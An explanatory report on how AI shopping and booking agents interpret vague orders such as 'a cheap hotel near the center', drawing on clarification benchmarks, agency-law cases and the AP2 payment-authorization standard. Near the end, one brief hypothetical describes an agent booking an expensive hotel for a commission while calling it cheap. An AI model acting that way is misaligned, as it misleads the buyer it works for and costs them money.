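The cost of 4 euros is also an assumption, and it depends on who the buyer is and what they are doing. Horvitz and Apacible, in *Learning and Reasoning about Interruption* (2003), measured this cost by the amount in dollars that a user would pay to avoid being interrupted. Their program estimated from computer activity, calendar entries, a camera and a microphone whether the user was, for example, concentrating, talking to someone or free. It then calculated

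expected cost = Σ (probability of each state) × (cost of an interruption in that state)

If a buyer has a 40% chance of being in a meeting, and would pay 20 euros to avoid a message there but only 2 euros at other times, the expected cost of a message is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 2 = 9.20 euros. A question whose answer is always right is worth 12 euros, so it is still worth asking, but one whose answer is 80% reliable is not. The agent could also wait until the meeting ends, if the hotels are unlikely to sell out by then. A silent message would disturb the buyer less than a call. In an example from the program's output, a phone call had the highest expected cost of six kinds of interruption, and a small silent preview on the screen had the lowest.

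Questions can burden users in ways other than taking up time. Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) found that people who were interrupted finished their tasks faster and just as well, but with more stress and frustration. Two personality measures, openness to experience and the need for personal structure, predicted how disruptive the interruptions were. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) count the number of questions and add penalties for questions that are hard to read and for avoidable ones, such as asking for a price that the agent could look up on the product page.

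They also propose a method that doesn't require knowing a user's exact cost. An agent's designer can calculate the cost at which asking and not asking are equally good, and then only has to know whether a user's cost is above or below it. Users who value their attention more highly are better off with fewer questions. In the hotel example, the break-even cost is 12 euros for a nonrefundable room and 3 euros for a refundable one.

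Designers can also describe the buyer to the agent in words. *LHAW* (2026) told agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 that their user was a supervisor waiting to answer, an available ordinary user, or a busy executive. Agents with the executive were told to ask only if they would otherwise get a fact wrong, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Agents gained more from each question when the user's time was more valuable. But an agent given an instruction like the one for the executive must still decide whether 35 euros a night is a minor detail.

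Some people may like to be asked. In the meeting study, participants who had spoken little compared an AI host that asked them questions with one that intervened on its own. All but one preferred the host that asked, even though they had to answer its questions. They were already in a conversation, though, and might have felt differently about a question that interrupted something else. LookOut allowed for such differences by letting users change the values of the outcomes or set the two probability limits. A purchasing agent could offer a simpler setting, such as "ask me if a wrong guess could cost more than 20 euros".

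## Experiments with shopping agents that can ask

An agent can judge whether a question is worth asking only if it notices that the request leaves something open. Researchers have tested this with agents that can question a simulated buyer, usually a second language model that knows which product is right. In most of these experiments, they remove a detail, such as a color, a size or a price limit, from a complete request, and the simulated buyer knows that detail exactly. Someone who asks for a "cheap" hotel may have no exact figure to give, so most of the results show how agents handle missing details, not vague words.

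### Noticing that a detail is missing

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five language models as shoppers in WebShop, a simulated online store with more than 1,000 products. Half of the requests were complete. Matsnev removed details such as color and material from the other half but kept the product type and price limit, so the agent never had to decide what price the buyer would accept.

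The agent could search, click, buy or ask for clarification. If it asked about an incomplete request, it received the full original request. Matsnev's version of the agent also had to rate how unclear the request was before each action. A rating of 0 meant the request had exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 meant the buyer probably had an unstated preference, and 1 meant critical details were missing. The agent had to ask if the rating was 0.5 or higher.

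A simpler version rated only its confidence in its next action. That confidence can be low because many products look alike or because the request is unclear, but asking the buyer a question helps only when the request is unclear.

Each model did 100 tasks with each version. Matsnev then checked whether the agent had asked when details were missing and had not asked when the request was complete. The percentages in the table are for the version that rated the request, and they follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Matsnev published. The F1 score falls when an agent fails to ask about incomplete requests and when it asks about complete ones.

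| Model | Asked when details were missing | Asked when the request was complete | F1 with the rating | F1 with confidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 83% | 39% | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70% | 58% | 0.61 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 51% | 51% | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26% | 84% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11% | 26% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The rating improved the F1 score of all five models. But half of the requests were incomplete, so an agent that always asked would score 0.67, and only GLM-4.7 scored higher. Qwen3.5 asked equally often whether or not the request was complete, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5.1 asked more often when it was complete.

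Matsnev doesn't explain this reversal. One possible reason is that a complete request contains several conditions, and an agent that can't find a product meeting them all may ask the buyer. Many more products fit an incomplete request. "A cheap hotel near the center" is also easy to satisfy, so an agent that finds hotel D at 85 euros and 1.8 km has no reason to ask.

The models did better when the missing information was more obvious. In a simulated household, Matsnev removed the object or the destination from instructions, leaving commands such as "put a mug somewhere". The five models averaged an F1 score of 0.68 in the household and 0.46 in the store.

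Matsnev also found that agents that had to rate the request sometimes debated at length whether it was clear and gave little thought to the purchase. GPT-5.1 bought the right product in 24.5% of tasks with the simpler version and in 13.6% when it had to rate the request. GLM-4.7, which was best at asking at the right time, improved from 11.2% to 19.0% with the rating.

A buyer who writes "cheap" leaves a preference open, so an agent that followed the scale would rate the hotel request at 0.5 or more and ask every time. It would ask even when hotel F suits the buyer whatever the exact price limit is, because the scale doesn't account for whether an answer would change the purchase.

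Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied agents that search the literature and write reports. To see what people leave out of their questions, they collected those that three junior researchers asked such an agent over two weeks. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions, and in 176 cases the last version contained information that the first lacked. In 45% of these cases the first version lacked the scope, such as a period or place, in 37% a technical term, and in 33% a preference about the answer.

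Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks. In one question, the technical term "non-aspirin NSAIDs" became "pain relievers". These changes leave out details or use broader terms, but they don't add words with an uncertain threshold, such as "cheap". The researchers gave both versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools, and a language model graded the answers against the complete question.

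Removing just the scope or a technical term from a question made the agents' answers fit the complete question significantly worse, but their citations supported their claims about as often as before. Wen and colleagues also found that the agents had trouble noticing the gap and often went ahead without asking when they did notice it. Their searches relied less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training.

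Wrong guesses about what a user meant are hard to spot because the answer is well supported. Similarly, every detail of a hotel confirmation can be correct even though the agent misjudged what the user meant by "cheap".

### How much a question adds

In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang and colleagues limited how many questions an agent could ask. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6, on customer service for a shop, an airline and a phone company, and on shopping in WebShop. The shopping requests named only a product, as in "Find me milks & creams." The simulated shopper had other requirements, such as dietary needs, package size and a price cap, but revealed each one only when the agent asked about it. The requests were again missing information, this time including the price limit.

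Without a limit on questions, the agents asked an average of 2.84 per session. The next table shows the average task score out of 100 and the burden on the user's attention, which depends on the number and quality of the questions. Of the task scores, the researchers report only the one without a limit. The others follow from how many points the agents lost under each limit and how much of the gain from asking remained.

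| Questions allowed | Task score | Attention cost, compared with no limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 35.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 42.3 | 27% |
| 2 | 45.4 | 48% |
| 3 | 46.6 | 64% |
| no limit | 49.4 | 100% |

Allowing one question added about 7 points, a second added 3, and a third added 1. Removing the limit added another 3 points but raised the cost by more than half. Telling agents to ask sparingly was a poor substitute for a limit because it cut the cost by only 16%.

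Some models gained much more from asking questions than others. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained between 7 and 8 points per unit of attention, and the others gained at most 3.3. On the phone company's tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions and gained 31.9. With a unit of attention valued at three points, as in the researchers' example, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one, so a single question limit would not suit every model.

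To check the attention cost, two annotators read 60 pairs of conversations in which the agents had asked equally many questions. When they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher calculated attention cost more tiring 75% of the time. The usefulness of the questions alone predicted this almost as well, while their length predicted it barely better than chance. This supports the longer kind of question that shows C and F with their prices and walking times, provided that the agent needs the answer. However, the annotators read other people's conversations and did not have to answer the questions themselves.

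Asking looks less useful in tests on real search queries. *Route, Don't Guess* (Gudla, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of finding products with GPT-5.4, using 1,500 queries from an Amazon data set in which people had rated how well each product matched the query. The paper's score runs from 0 to 1 and rises when better matches appear higher among the first ten results.

| Method | Score |
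|---|---|
| Search with the buyer's words | 0.492 |
| Ask a question, then search with a new query | 0.502 |
| Reword the query without seeing any results, then search | 0.508 |
| Read the first results, reword the query, then search | 0.523 |
| Read the first results, ask about an ambiguity in them, reword, then search | 0.541 |

Asking a plain question did not significantly improve the results. Asking helped only when the agent also used the products it had found to work out what was wrong with the search. This supports the advice that a hotel agent should search before it asks.

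The averages combine large gains and some losses. On the quarter of queries where the direct search did worst, the last method raised the score from 0.069 to 0.271. On the quarter where it did best, the score fell by 0.060 when the language model intervened, because the new wording moved away from what the buyer had asked for. Part of this contrast comes from how Gudla and colleagues sorted the queries. Scores near zero can hardly fall and scores near the top can hardly rise, so almost any change would seem to help the first group and hurt the second.

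The difficult queries contained misspellings ("longgines"), missing endings ("cat front door ma") or odd phrasing ("iphone charger without electricity"). None of these examples contains a vague word with a threshold, such as "cheap". Short general queries such as "gift for dad" gained 0.050 from asking, while queries with a brand, such as "nike shoes", lost 0.010. "Cheap hotel" is closer to "gift for dad" because neither names a particular product, but a hotel agent can at least sort by price.

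### Choosing which question to ask

An agent that could recognize useful questions would need no fixed limit on how many it asks. Zhang and colleagues tried to build such an agent using a version of Dong and colleagues' method, in which the model estimates the value of a question and asks it only if the estimate is high enough.

With the same limit on questions, three GPT models scored 4.5 points lower with this method than without it. A language model judge also rated the questions less useful. Among the questions that the method approved, estimated value did not correlate with the judge's rating.

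Zhang and colleagues caution that this applies to their version of the method, not to the original in its original setting. Their version measured how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, not whether the answer would lead to a better result.

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the traveler prefers would reveal something about the traveler but would not help the agent choose a flight, while asking about an arrival deadline would. Similarly, asking about breakfast does not help an agent choose a hotel if every hotel within the limits serves it.

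*CLEAT* describes a training method that estimates the value of a question by trying it out. From the same point in a conversation, the agent continues several times without the question and several times after asking it. The value is the difference between the average results:

value of asking = average result after asking − average result without asking

Suppose an agent books a suitable flight in 5 of 10 attempts without asking, in 5 of 10 after asking about the airline and in 9 of 10 after asking about the deadline. A question's value is the increase in the success rate, which is 0 for the airline question and 0.4 for the deadline question. A small separate program learns to predict these values, while the agent uses the same attempts to learn to ask better questions and use the answers. The program and the agent have to keep learning together, because a question adds little if the agent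 ignores the answer.

Huang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in this way. It had the best average score in all ten test settings and beat the strongest rival by 13.2 points on travel planning. The users in these tests left goals unstated or made false assumptions, so the tests did not test vague words separately either. Using the value of information without this training raised the model's travel score from 27% to 49%, but lowered its score in another setting of the same benchmark from 49% to 39%. The training requires a simulator that knows the user's goal and can restart the conversation, which a company can't do with real buyers.

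An agent can also check a question before sending it. Zhang and colleagues had the model compare each question with a record of what the user had already said. This removed 20% of the least useful questions but only 5% of the most useful ones. Without the record, the check removed useful and useless questions alike.

In WebShop, the check also blocked questions that the agent needed to ask. It often mistook the options on a product page for the shopper's preferences. A page that lists waist sizes does not show which size the shopper wears. When the researchers required a specific reason for blocking a question, the average score of three GPT models rose from 40.0 to 45.2. A hotel agent could make the same error with prices, since a list from 55 to 320 euros does not show what the buyer wants to pay.

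In the store, the larger problem was that agents asked too few of the right questions. Each shopper had an average of 7.1 unstated requirements, and even agents that could ask unlimited questions learned only 31% of them.

Other shopping agents hardly benefited from asking more often. *EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested seven models on 662 tasks with real Amazon products. The opening request contained some of the buyer's requirements, a stored profile contained others, and the agent could learn the rest only by asking.

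GPT-5.4 asked a question in every task, usually almost immediately, while Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models each asked in only 10 to 20% of tasks. Yet GPT-5.4's recommendations met 70.9% of the requirements that only a question could reveal, and Claude Opus 4.6's met 68.6%. Products that meet the visible requirements probably often meet the hidden ones too. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of asking.

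Some requests in EComAgentBench only hint at a requirement. This kind of gap is closer to a vague word than the others are. The seven models' average accuracy fell from 51.8% for requests with at most one hint to 27.2% for those with three or more. Additional explicit requirements had no such effect. Du and colleagues still assign one correct value to each hint, such as a certain product feature, so an agent has something definite to discover.

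### Buyers who cannot answer

All the simulated buyers described so far can say what they want when asked. Saracay and colleagues consider this unrealistic for many real buyers. They built CoShop, the shopping benchmark whose search tool avoids over-interpreting vague words, around buyers who form their preferences during the conversation.

These experiments use a distinction from economics between three kinds of preference. Buyers can state some preferences, such as size, if the agent asks. They may recognize others, such as a style they like, only after seeing products. For the rest, they need an explanation first. For example, few people can say whether they prefer viscose or lyocell until someone describes the difference.

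A CoShop buyer starts with preferences on only a few relevant features, an average of 3.9 out of 36.7 for clothing. Questions alone can reveal their preferences on about 6 features, but another 21 require examples and 9 require an explanation. The agent talks with the buyer for up to five turns and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the buyer picks the item the benchmark defines as correct, so it can fail even when that item is on its list.

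Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 94.3% of the time when it was given all the preferences at the start, but only 27.6% of the time after a conversation. None of the five models exceeded 56% for clothing, films or books. Saracay and colleagues found that the reports often omitted or misdescribed features that the buyer needed in order to choose. The buyers also learned too little from the agents during the conversation to recognize the right item.

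To check their assumptions about buyers, the researchers asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features. Participants could answer directly or ask for examples or an explanation, and all of them asked for help at least once. They could then state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after an explanation. Any non-empty answer counted as a preference, so these figures don't show whether people would stand by their answers when buying a sweater.

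CoShop treats price as a feature buyers can answer a question about, so it is a poor model of someone who asks for "something cheap" with no figure in mind. The sweater study suggests that some buyers need help first. Price was one of its ten features, and gender was the only one to which all 25 people reacted in the same way, so at least one participant wanted help before answering the question about price. Similarly, a buyer who hasn't stayed in a city for years may need to see C at 75 euros and F at 110 before they can say what they would pay.

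Human travel agents do much of this interpretation in conversation. For *How Constraints and Preferences Shape Travel Planning* (2026), Sun, Cao and colleagues interviewed eight travelers and nine travel agents, whose experience ranged from two to more than 40 years. The travelers also spent about half an hour with each of two AI planning tools, Gemini and Tripadvisor's.

The tools tended to rush to a complete itinerary, which left travelers with generic plans, and they responded only to needs that the travelers had stated. The human agents first tried to find out what their clients cared about. They also looked for ambiguities and helped clients resolve conflicts between their wishes.

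In the hotel example, a travel agent might point out that cheap and near conflict. Prices start at 110 euros within 1 km, but a buyer who accepts a 22-minute walk can pay 85. The buyer can then choose between the two without defining either word. Sun and colleagues recommend that planning tools keep the traveler's constraints and preferences visible and let people change them as they learn more. The price sliders in Setlur and Kumar's chart program follow the same principle.

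The interviews used tools from 2024, so current tools may ask more questions. The study also covered whole trips, which people often plan over weeks. A traveler who needs a room tonight may prefer a quick proposal to a careful conversation.

### Buyers who misspeak or change their minds

Even a buyer who knows what they want may say it wrongly. In *Beyond Oracle Communication*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026) built the Drift-Bench++ tests for this from existing benchmarks, including WebShop. They start with a request that has a known correct result and introduce one of 11 kinds of error. A buyer may leave out a condition, state a wrong value, believe something false or word the request unclearly.

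Two language models must then independently agree on what has changed. A program also checks that the change has the intended effect. If the buyer leaves out a condition, for example, more products should fit the request. Obscure phrasing must not change the correct result.

"Cheap" fits neither case. It sets no limit, but it differs from leaving out the price because it still rules out hotel J for almost everyone. It is also not an obscure way of saying "at most 100 euros", because the buyer may not have decided on a number. The benchmark can test missing and mistaken price limits, but it needs a single correct result for each request, and a request with a vague word does not always have one.

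The simulated buyers have limited patience. Each question uses some of it up, and a proposal that the buyer rejects uses up more:

patience left = patience before − cost of the agent's action

Suppose a buyer starts with 10 points of patience, and each question uses up 2 and each rejected proposal 5. After three questions, 4 points are left, which is enough for two more questions but not for a rejected proposal. When too little patience is left for an action, the agent can't take it and has to decide with what it knows. Zhang and colleagues' experiment on question limits restricted only the number of questions, so an agent couldn't trade a question for a proposal.

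The buyers can also change their minds without saying so, which may happen when their patience runs low or a question makes them reconsider. For instance, after the agent asks about distance, a buyer who wanted hotel D may decide that a short walk matters more. The number of possible changes is fixed in advance, so asking more questions doesn't cause more changes of mind. Five types of buyer, based on research into how people make decisions, differ in how patient they are, how much they reveal and how easily they reconsider.

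The agents in Drift-Bench++ consistently did better when they interacted more effectively, but they still did far worse than an agent that knew the buyer's current wishes. The researchers also found the same kinds of misunderstanding in sessions from a real agent platform, but they don't name the platform, so outsiders can't easily verify this.

An agent's question can change what the buyer wants, which complicates the idea of a correct answer. Drift-Bench++ treats this as a switch from one definite preference to another. In CoShop, the buyer has no preference on the point until the agent raises it. If an agent asks, "Would you pay 25 euros more to be 800 meters closer?" and the buyer says yes, either description may be right. In both cases, the agent should book F, the closer option, rather than insist on the original request.

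### How simulated buyers differ from real ones

The results depend heavily on how the simulated buyer responds. In Matsnev's test, the buyer answered any request for clarification with every missing detail. The agent didn't have to choose a good question or avoid annoying the buyer. A real buyer asked "Which color?" probably wouldn't also give the size, material and price limit.

Gudla and colleagues tested how much the simulated buyer's knowledge affects the agent's score. Their usual buyer could see the right product while answering the agent's questions. On 510 queries, the agent scored 0.534 with this buyer, 0.516 with one that saw the product but gave only one general preference, and 0.507 with one that knew only the original query.

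An agent that read the results and reworded the query without asking anyone scored 0.512. Much of the benefit of asking may therefore have depended on the buyer knowing the answer perfectly. If real buyers are more like the least informed buyer tested, rewording alone would work slightly better than asking and would take none of their time.

How readily the buyer shares information can reverse a result. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to test their check on questions with a limit of one question per session. Adding the check to this limit raised the score by 11.7 points when the simulated users revealed only what the agent asked about, but lowered it by 2.5 points when they followed the benchmarks' original instructions. The researchers don't know which user behavior is more realistic and recommend testing both.

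Du and colleagues use a script for the buyer's replies instead of a language model, which would be less predictable. The agent receives a fixed answer if its question contains one of several keywords. This makes the test easy to repeat, but the script can miss a good question that uses other words. In a check of 651 suitable questions, it missed 24 (3.7%). The script also gives the same clear answer to a clumsy question as to a helpful one.

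None of these simulated buyers answers a question about price the way someone with a vague limit might. Researchers could build one that does from people's choices between real hotels, using the share of people who accept each price at each distance.

Suppose a simulated buyer answers "around 100" but would accept hotel F at 110 euros half the time because it is within 1 km of the center. An agent that turns the answer into a hard filter books D and never mentions F. An agent that shows both hotels lets the buyer pick F. With a simulated buyer whose limit is exactly 100 euros, both agents would book D and receive the same score.

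## Vague buying orders in the law of agency

Long before AI purchasing agents existed, merchants sent vague orders to distant ports, and some merchants refused the goods that arrived. Courts then had to decide who pays when an agent interprets an unclear order differently than the buyer intended. Their rules are part of the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others. Lawyers call the person who gives the order, here the buyer, the principal.

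### Ireland v Livingston

The leading English case is *Ireland v Livingston*, which the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, decided in 1872. In the usual account, Livingston, a merchant in Liverpool, wrote to Ireland's firm in Mauritius to order 500 tons of sugar. He set a maximum price and added that 50 tons more or less were "of no moment" if this helped the firm find a suitable ship. The firm sent about 400 tons, all it could buy within the price limit, and Livingston refused them.

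Livingston read his letter as an order for a single cargo of at least 450 tons. The firm took it as permission to buy up to about 500 tons and ship what it could get. The letter contained figures for quantity, tolerance and price, but they did not settle which reading was right. A lower court sided with Livingston, but on appeal the House of Lords ruled that he had to accept the sugar because the firm had acted reasonably and in good faith on one possible meaning of his letter.

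Courts elsewhere adopted the same rule. According to a Sri Lankan headnote on LawNet, if a principal's instructions allow two interpretations and the agent "fairly and honestly" acts on one of them, the principal can't escape the contract by saying that he meant the other. The buyer chose the words and could have made them clearer, while the agent has already spent money on the goods. Without the rule, a buyer could also wait to see how prices moved and then choose the more profitable interpretation.

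The rule protects agents but not sellers, because an agent only undertakes to carry out the buyer's instructions, while a seller who promises 500 tons and delivers 400 has broken the promise. The law report lists *Ireland v Livingston* under both "Principal and Agent" and "Vendor and Purchaser". It can also be unclear whether an online hotel company is an agent or a seller if it looks for rooms on the buyer's behalf and also sells them.

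Livingston's letter had two possible meanings, but "cheap" could mean any of a range of price limits, such as 80, 100 or 120 euros. A court applying the rule to "cheap" would probably ask whether the agent's limit fell within the range a reasonable person would accept.

### When an agent has to ask

More than a century later, the English Court of Appeal limited the rule in *European Asian Bank A.G. v. Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983). Indian buyers had bought cloves from sellers in Singapore and arranged payment by letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents the right documents. When the buyers heard that the ship and its cargo were lost, they got an Indian court to forbid Punjab and Sind Bank to pay. European Asian Bank sued Punjab and Sind Bank in England.

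The court accepted that agents can normally act on their instructions without asking questions. But an agent who relies on their own reading of an order must have acted reasonably. If they can see that the order is unclear and can easily ask about it, they may have to do so before acting.

In Livingston's time, a letter between Liverpool and Mauritius took weeks. An AI agent can message its buyer in seconds, so it has less excuse for guessing. The court's test doesn't include the time and attention a buyer needs to answer a question, though a judge could consider them when deciding whether the agent acted reasonably.

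Banks have tried to avoid the problem by requiring clear instructions. The 1993 edition of their standard rules for letters of credit called for instructions that are "complete and precise". *Unclear or Ambiguous Instructions in the World of Documentary Credits*, a note on a later case, points out that unclear instructions still reached the courts.

An agent usually doesn't have to question an order that is clear but unwise. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank had no general duty to refuse a payment its customer had been tricked into authorizing. A buyer who writes "book hotel J" has given a clear order, even if the room costs 320 euros a night.

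### The American rule on reasonable interpretation

Under section 2.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent has actual authority to make a purchase if the agent reasonably believes, from what the buyer has said or done, that the buyer wants it. The institute's Restatements summarize the law that American courts have developed. They don't bind courts, but judges often follow them.

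Section 2.02, which Open Casebook, a collection of teaching materials for law students, reproduces in part, explains when an agent's interpretation is reasonable:

1. If the agent knows what the buyer means by a word, that meaning applies.
2. If not, the agent has to read the word as a reasonable person in the agent's position would, given the context and what the agent has been told or has reason to know.

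When an agent knows what the buyer means by a word such as "cheap", that meaning takes priority over the usual one. For example, if a buyer has already turned down a 95-euro room as too expensive, the agent can't defend a 110-euro booking by showing that most travelers would call it cheap.

The interpretation also has to start from the buyer's own words or conduct. In one of Open Casebook's examples, an assistant buys their boss a 5-dollar coffee because of a magazine article and has the seller send the boss the bill. The assistant probably has no actual authority, because the idea came from the article and not from the boss. An agent that uses average hotel prices to interpret "cheap" is more likely to have authority, because the word came from the buyer. An agent that adds a spa package because travelers tend to like spas is closer to the coffee example.

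An agent's authority also covers minor steps that the task requires. An order to fix the brakes lets the agent buy the necessary parts but not open a laboratory to develop new ones. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers working for homeowners ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms printed on them. The court held that the homeowners had to abide by those terms. By the same reasoning, a buyer may have to abide by the cancellation rules that an agent accepts while booking a room.

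Some buyers leave the judgment to the agent. In an American shipping case on law.co, a witness who had gone to South America with a trading vessel testified that the owners had expressly authorized him to buy a cargo of sugar if he judged it "cheap enough". Such an order gives the agent more freedom than "buy cheap sugar", because the owners have agreed to rely on the agent's opinion of the price. Someone booking a hotel can do the same by writing "book whatever you think is a good price".

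### Orders without a delivery date

Sales law has its own vague standard for deliveries. If the parties have not agreed on a time, the seller has a "reasonable time" to deliver under section 2-309 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have adopted with variations. Article 33 of the United Nations convention on international sales (CISG) sets the same standard if the contract gives neither a date nor a period, but the convention does not normally cover goods bought for personal use.

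A reasonable delivery time depends on the goods and the circumstances. Ten weeks may be reasonable for a sofa made to order but not for a book in stock. The word "soon" affects what is reasonable only if it reaches the seller. If the buyer tells the agent "soon" and the agent places an ordinary order, the seller doesn't know the buyer is in a hurry. The buyer can then complain to the agent about a slow delivery but may have no claim against the seller.

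In *Law v. Cross*, a nineteenth-century US Supreme Court case, Law told his agent Cross to buy two cargoes of coal already at sea and send them to San Francisco "as soon as possible". Within four days of receiving the order, Cross replied that he had bought 500 tons on one ship and 444 tons on another.

Cross had also gone beyond his instructions in buying coal for Law. According to the court's opinion, Law could accept or reject the purchase, but if he didn't reject it within a reasonable time after hearing of it, his silence counted as acceptance. Otherwise he could have waited, then kept the coal if the price rose and refused it if the price fell. A hotel buyer who reads a confirmation and does nothing for two weeks may likewise lose the right to object.

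### The hotel at 110 and at 210 euros

No reported court decision settles how much a "cheap hotel near the center" may cost. The table shows how the rules would probably apply if a human travel agent booked hotel F at 110 euros or hotel I at 210 euros.

| Circumstances | F at 110 euros | I at 210 euros |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer has said nothing else | Reasonable: F is the cheapest hotel within 1 km | Not reasonable: only J costs more |
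| The buyer has turned down a 95-euro room as too expensive | Not reasonable | Not reasonable |
| The buyer has called 200-euro rooms cheap on earlier trips | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Only I and J have rooms left | Not available | Doubtful: I is the cheaper one, but the agent should ask |

In the first row, a buyer who privately meant 80 euros would have to accept F, just as Livingston had to accept the sugar. The agent only has to show that its reading was reasonable, so the buyer could not refuse F by arguing that D, at 85 euros and 1.8 km from the center, was the better choice.

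The 1983 decision gives the buyer a stronger argument. The word "cheap" is obviously vague, and an agent that booked a nonrefundable room while the buyer was online could easily have asked what the buyer meant. The court held only that an agent may have to ask, so a judge would probably also consider the amount at stake, which grows with the length of the stay.

Interpreting "cheap" to include option I is unreasonable, even if the agent honestly believes that I is cheap. An agent who books I for the commission and calls it cheap also acts in bad faith.

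The buyer may have to pay for hotel I anyway. Under the rule of apparent authority, a purchase binds the buyer if the seller reasonably believes, because of something the buyer said or did, that the agent may make it (Open Casebook, *Apparent Authority*, 2025). Suppose the buyer has registered the agent with a booking website and stored a credit card there. The hotel sees a valid booking and doesn't know that the buyer asked for something "cheap". It can charge 210 euros, and the buyer has to recover the loss from the agent. If hotel F was available at 110 euros, the loss is roughly 100 euros a night, minus whatever the better location is worth to the buyer.

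### When the agent is software

All these rules assume that the agent is a person or a company. The Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons who both consent to it. English law also requires consent, according to a 1968 House of Lords decision quoted in Legal Guide's *Principal & Third Party*. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, concludes that a computer program can't be an agent even if it acts as an intermediary. An AI purchasing agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, and it can't owe the buyer 100 euros.

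The company that runs the software can be an agent, since companies can consent and pay damages, but whether it is one depends on what it has agreed to do. A company that offers to "find and book the right hotel for you" sounds like a travel agent. One that sells a program that the buyer sets up and controls is more like a toolmaker. If the program is only a tool, a court could treat the booking as the buyer's own act. The buyer would then need another claim against the company, for example under the service contract or consumer law.

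The company's terms of service may state that it is not the buyer's agent, but this doesn't necessarily settle the matter. In the 1968 decision, Lord Pearson explained that two parties can be principal and agent even if they "have professed to disclaim it", as long as they have agreed to what the law regards as agency.

If the company is the agent, a court also has to decide whether the software's interpretation was reasonable. Language models can set different limits for the same request on different runs, so a model's choice of 210 euros is weak evidence that the limit was reasonable. The Restatement's test would compare the booking with what a reasonable person in the company's position would have done. That person might know every booking the buyer had made through the service, which would make it harder to excuse a limit that ignored them. A court that looked for good faith would have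 to examine the company's choices, such as whether it programmed the software to favor hotels that pay the company a commission.

### What a payment authorization states in numbers

Before any dispute reaches a court, companies that process payments need to know what the buyer has approved. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard announced in September 2025, lets software show them what that is. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and several payment companies as parties who might be accountable for a wrong purchase, but does not specify which of them would be.

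Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a buyer who will be away signs an advance authorization called an open mandate. The agent must first give the buyer its interpretation of what to buy. A screen that doesn't rely on a language model then shows the conditions, and the buyer approves them. Once the agent finds a purchase, software for the seller and the payment companies checks it against those conditions.

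The standard's example is a buyer who wants two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than 1,000 dollars. The price limit fits the format directly, but the location does not. The table shows how an agent could convert the hotel request.

| In the request | In the authorization |
|---|---|
| "cheap" | a maximum of 12,000 cents, in euros |
| "near the center" | the identifiers of acceptable rooms, for example at D and F |
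| "a hotel" | a quantity of 1 |
| "soon" | a first and last date for the payment, but not for the delivery |

AP2's *Payment Mandate* requires a price range to have a currency and a maximum in whole cents. The minimum is optional. However, one of the page's examples gives the maximum as 100.50. A program that treated a limit of 120 euros as 120 cents would reject every hotel on the list. Under the limit in the table, a payment of 11,000 cents for F passes and one of 21,000 cents for I fails.

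The signed conditions are optional under the general rules of AP2's *Agent Authorization*, so an authorization doesn't have to contain a price limit. Without one, the list of acceptable rooms is the main protection against a high price. The final authorization for a particular purchase must always contain the exact amount.

Products and sellers can still have names that help the buyer recognize them. But under the rules for AP2's *Checkout Mandate*, a product matches only if its identifier is on the list, so a title such as "a charming room near the cathedral" has no effect on matching. Developers can add new kinds of condition if they also supply a procedure for checking them. "Within 2 km of the central point" or "in the cheapest third of rooms within 2 km" could work, but "cheap" alone could not. If a seller's software doesn't recognize a condition, the check fails, and the seller can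 ask the buyer to approve the finished purchase directly.

An earlier version of AP2 left more of the buyer's request in words. The example in its *A2A Extension* contains the request "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", a requirement that the buyer can get a refund, and an expiry time, but no price. According to *Life of a Transaction*, the merchant received the buyer's description and decided whether it could meet the request. If a buyer asked for "a cheap hotel", a hotel could therefore judge whether its own price was cheap, although it would earn more by deciding that it was.

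Version 0.2 instead has the buyer approve a number before leaving. A buyer who approved a maximum of 120 euros would find it hard to argue later that "cheap" meant 80. The signed record can serve as evidence of what the buyer saw, but the standard leaves resolving disputes to others. It also has no field for the original request, so a buyer who claims the agent misread "cheap" would need a copy of the conversation.
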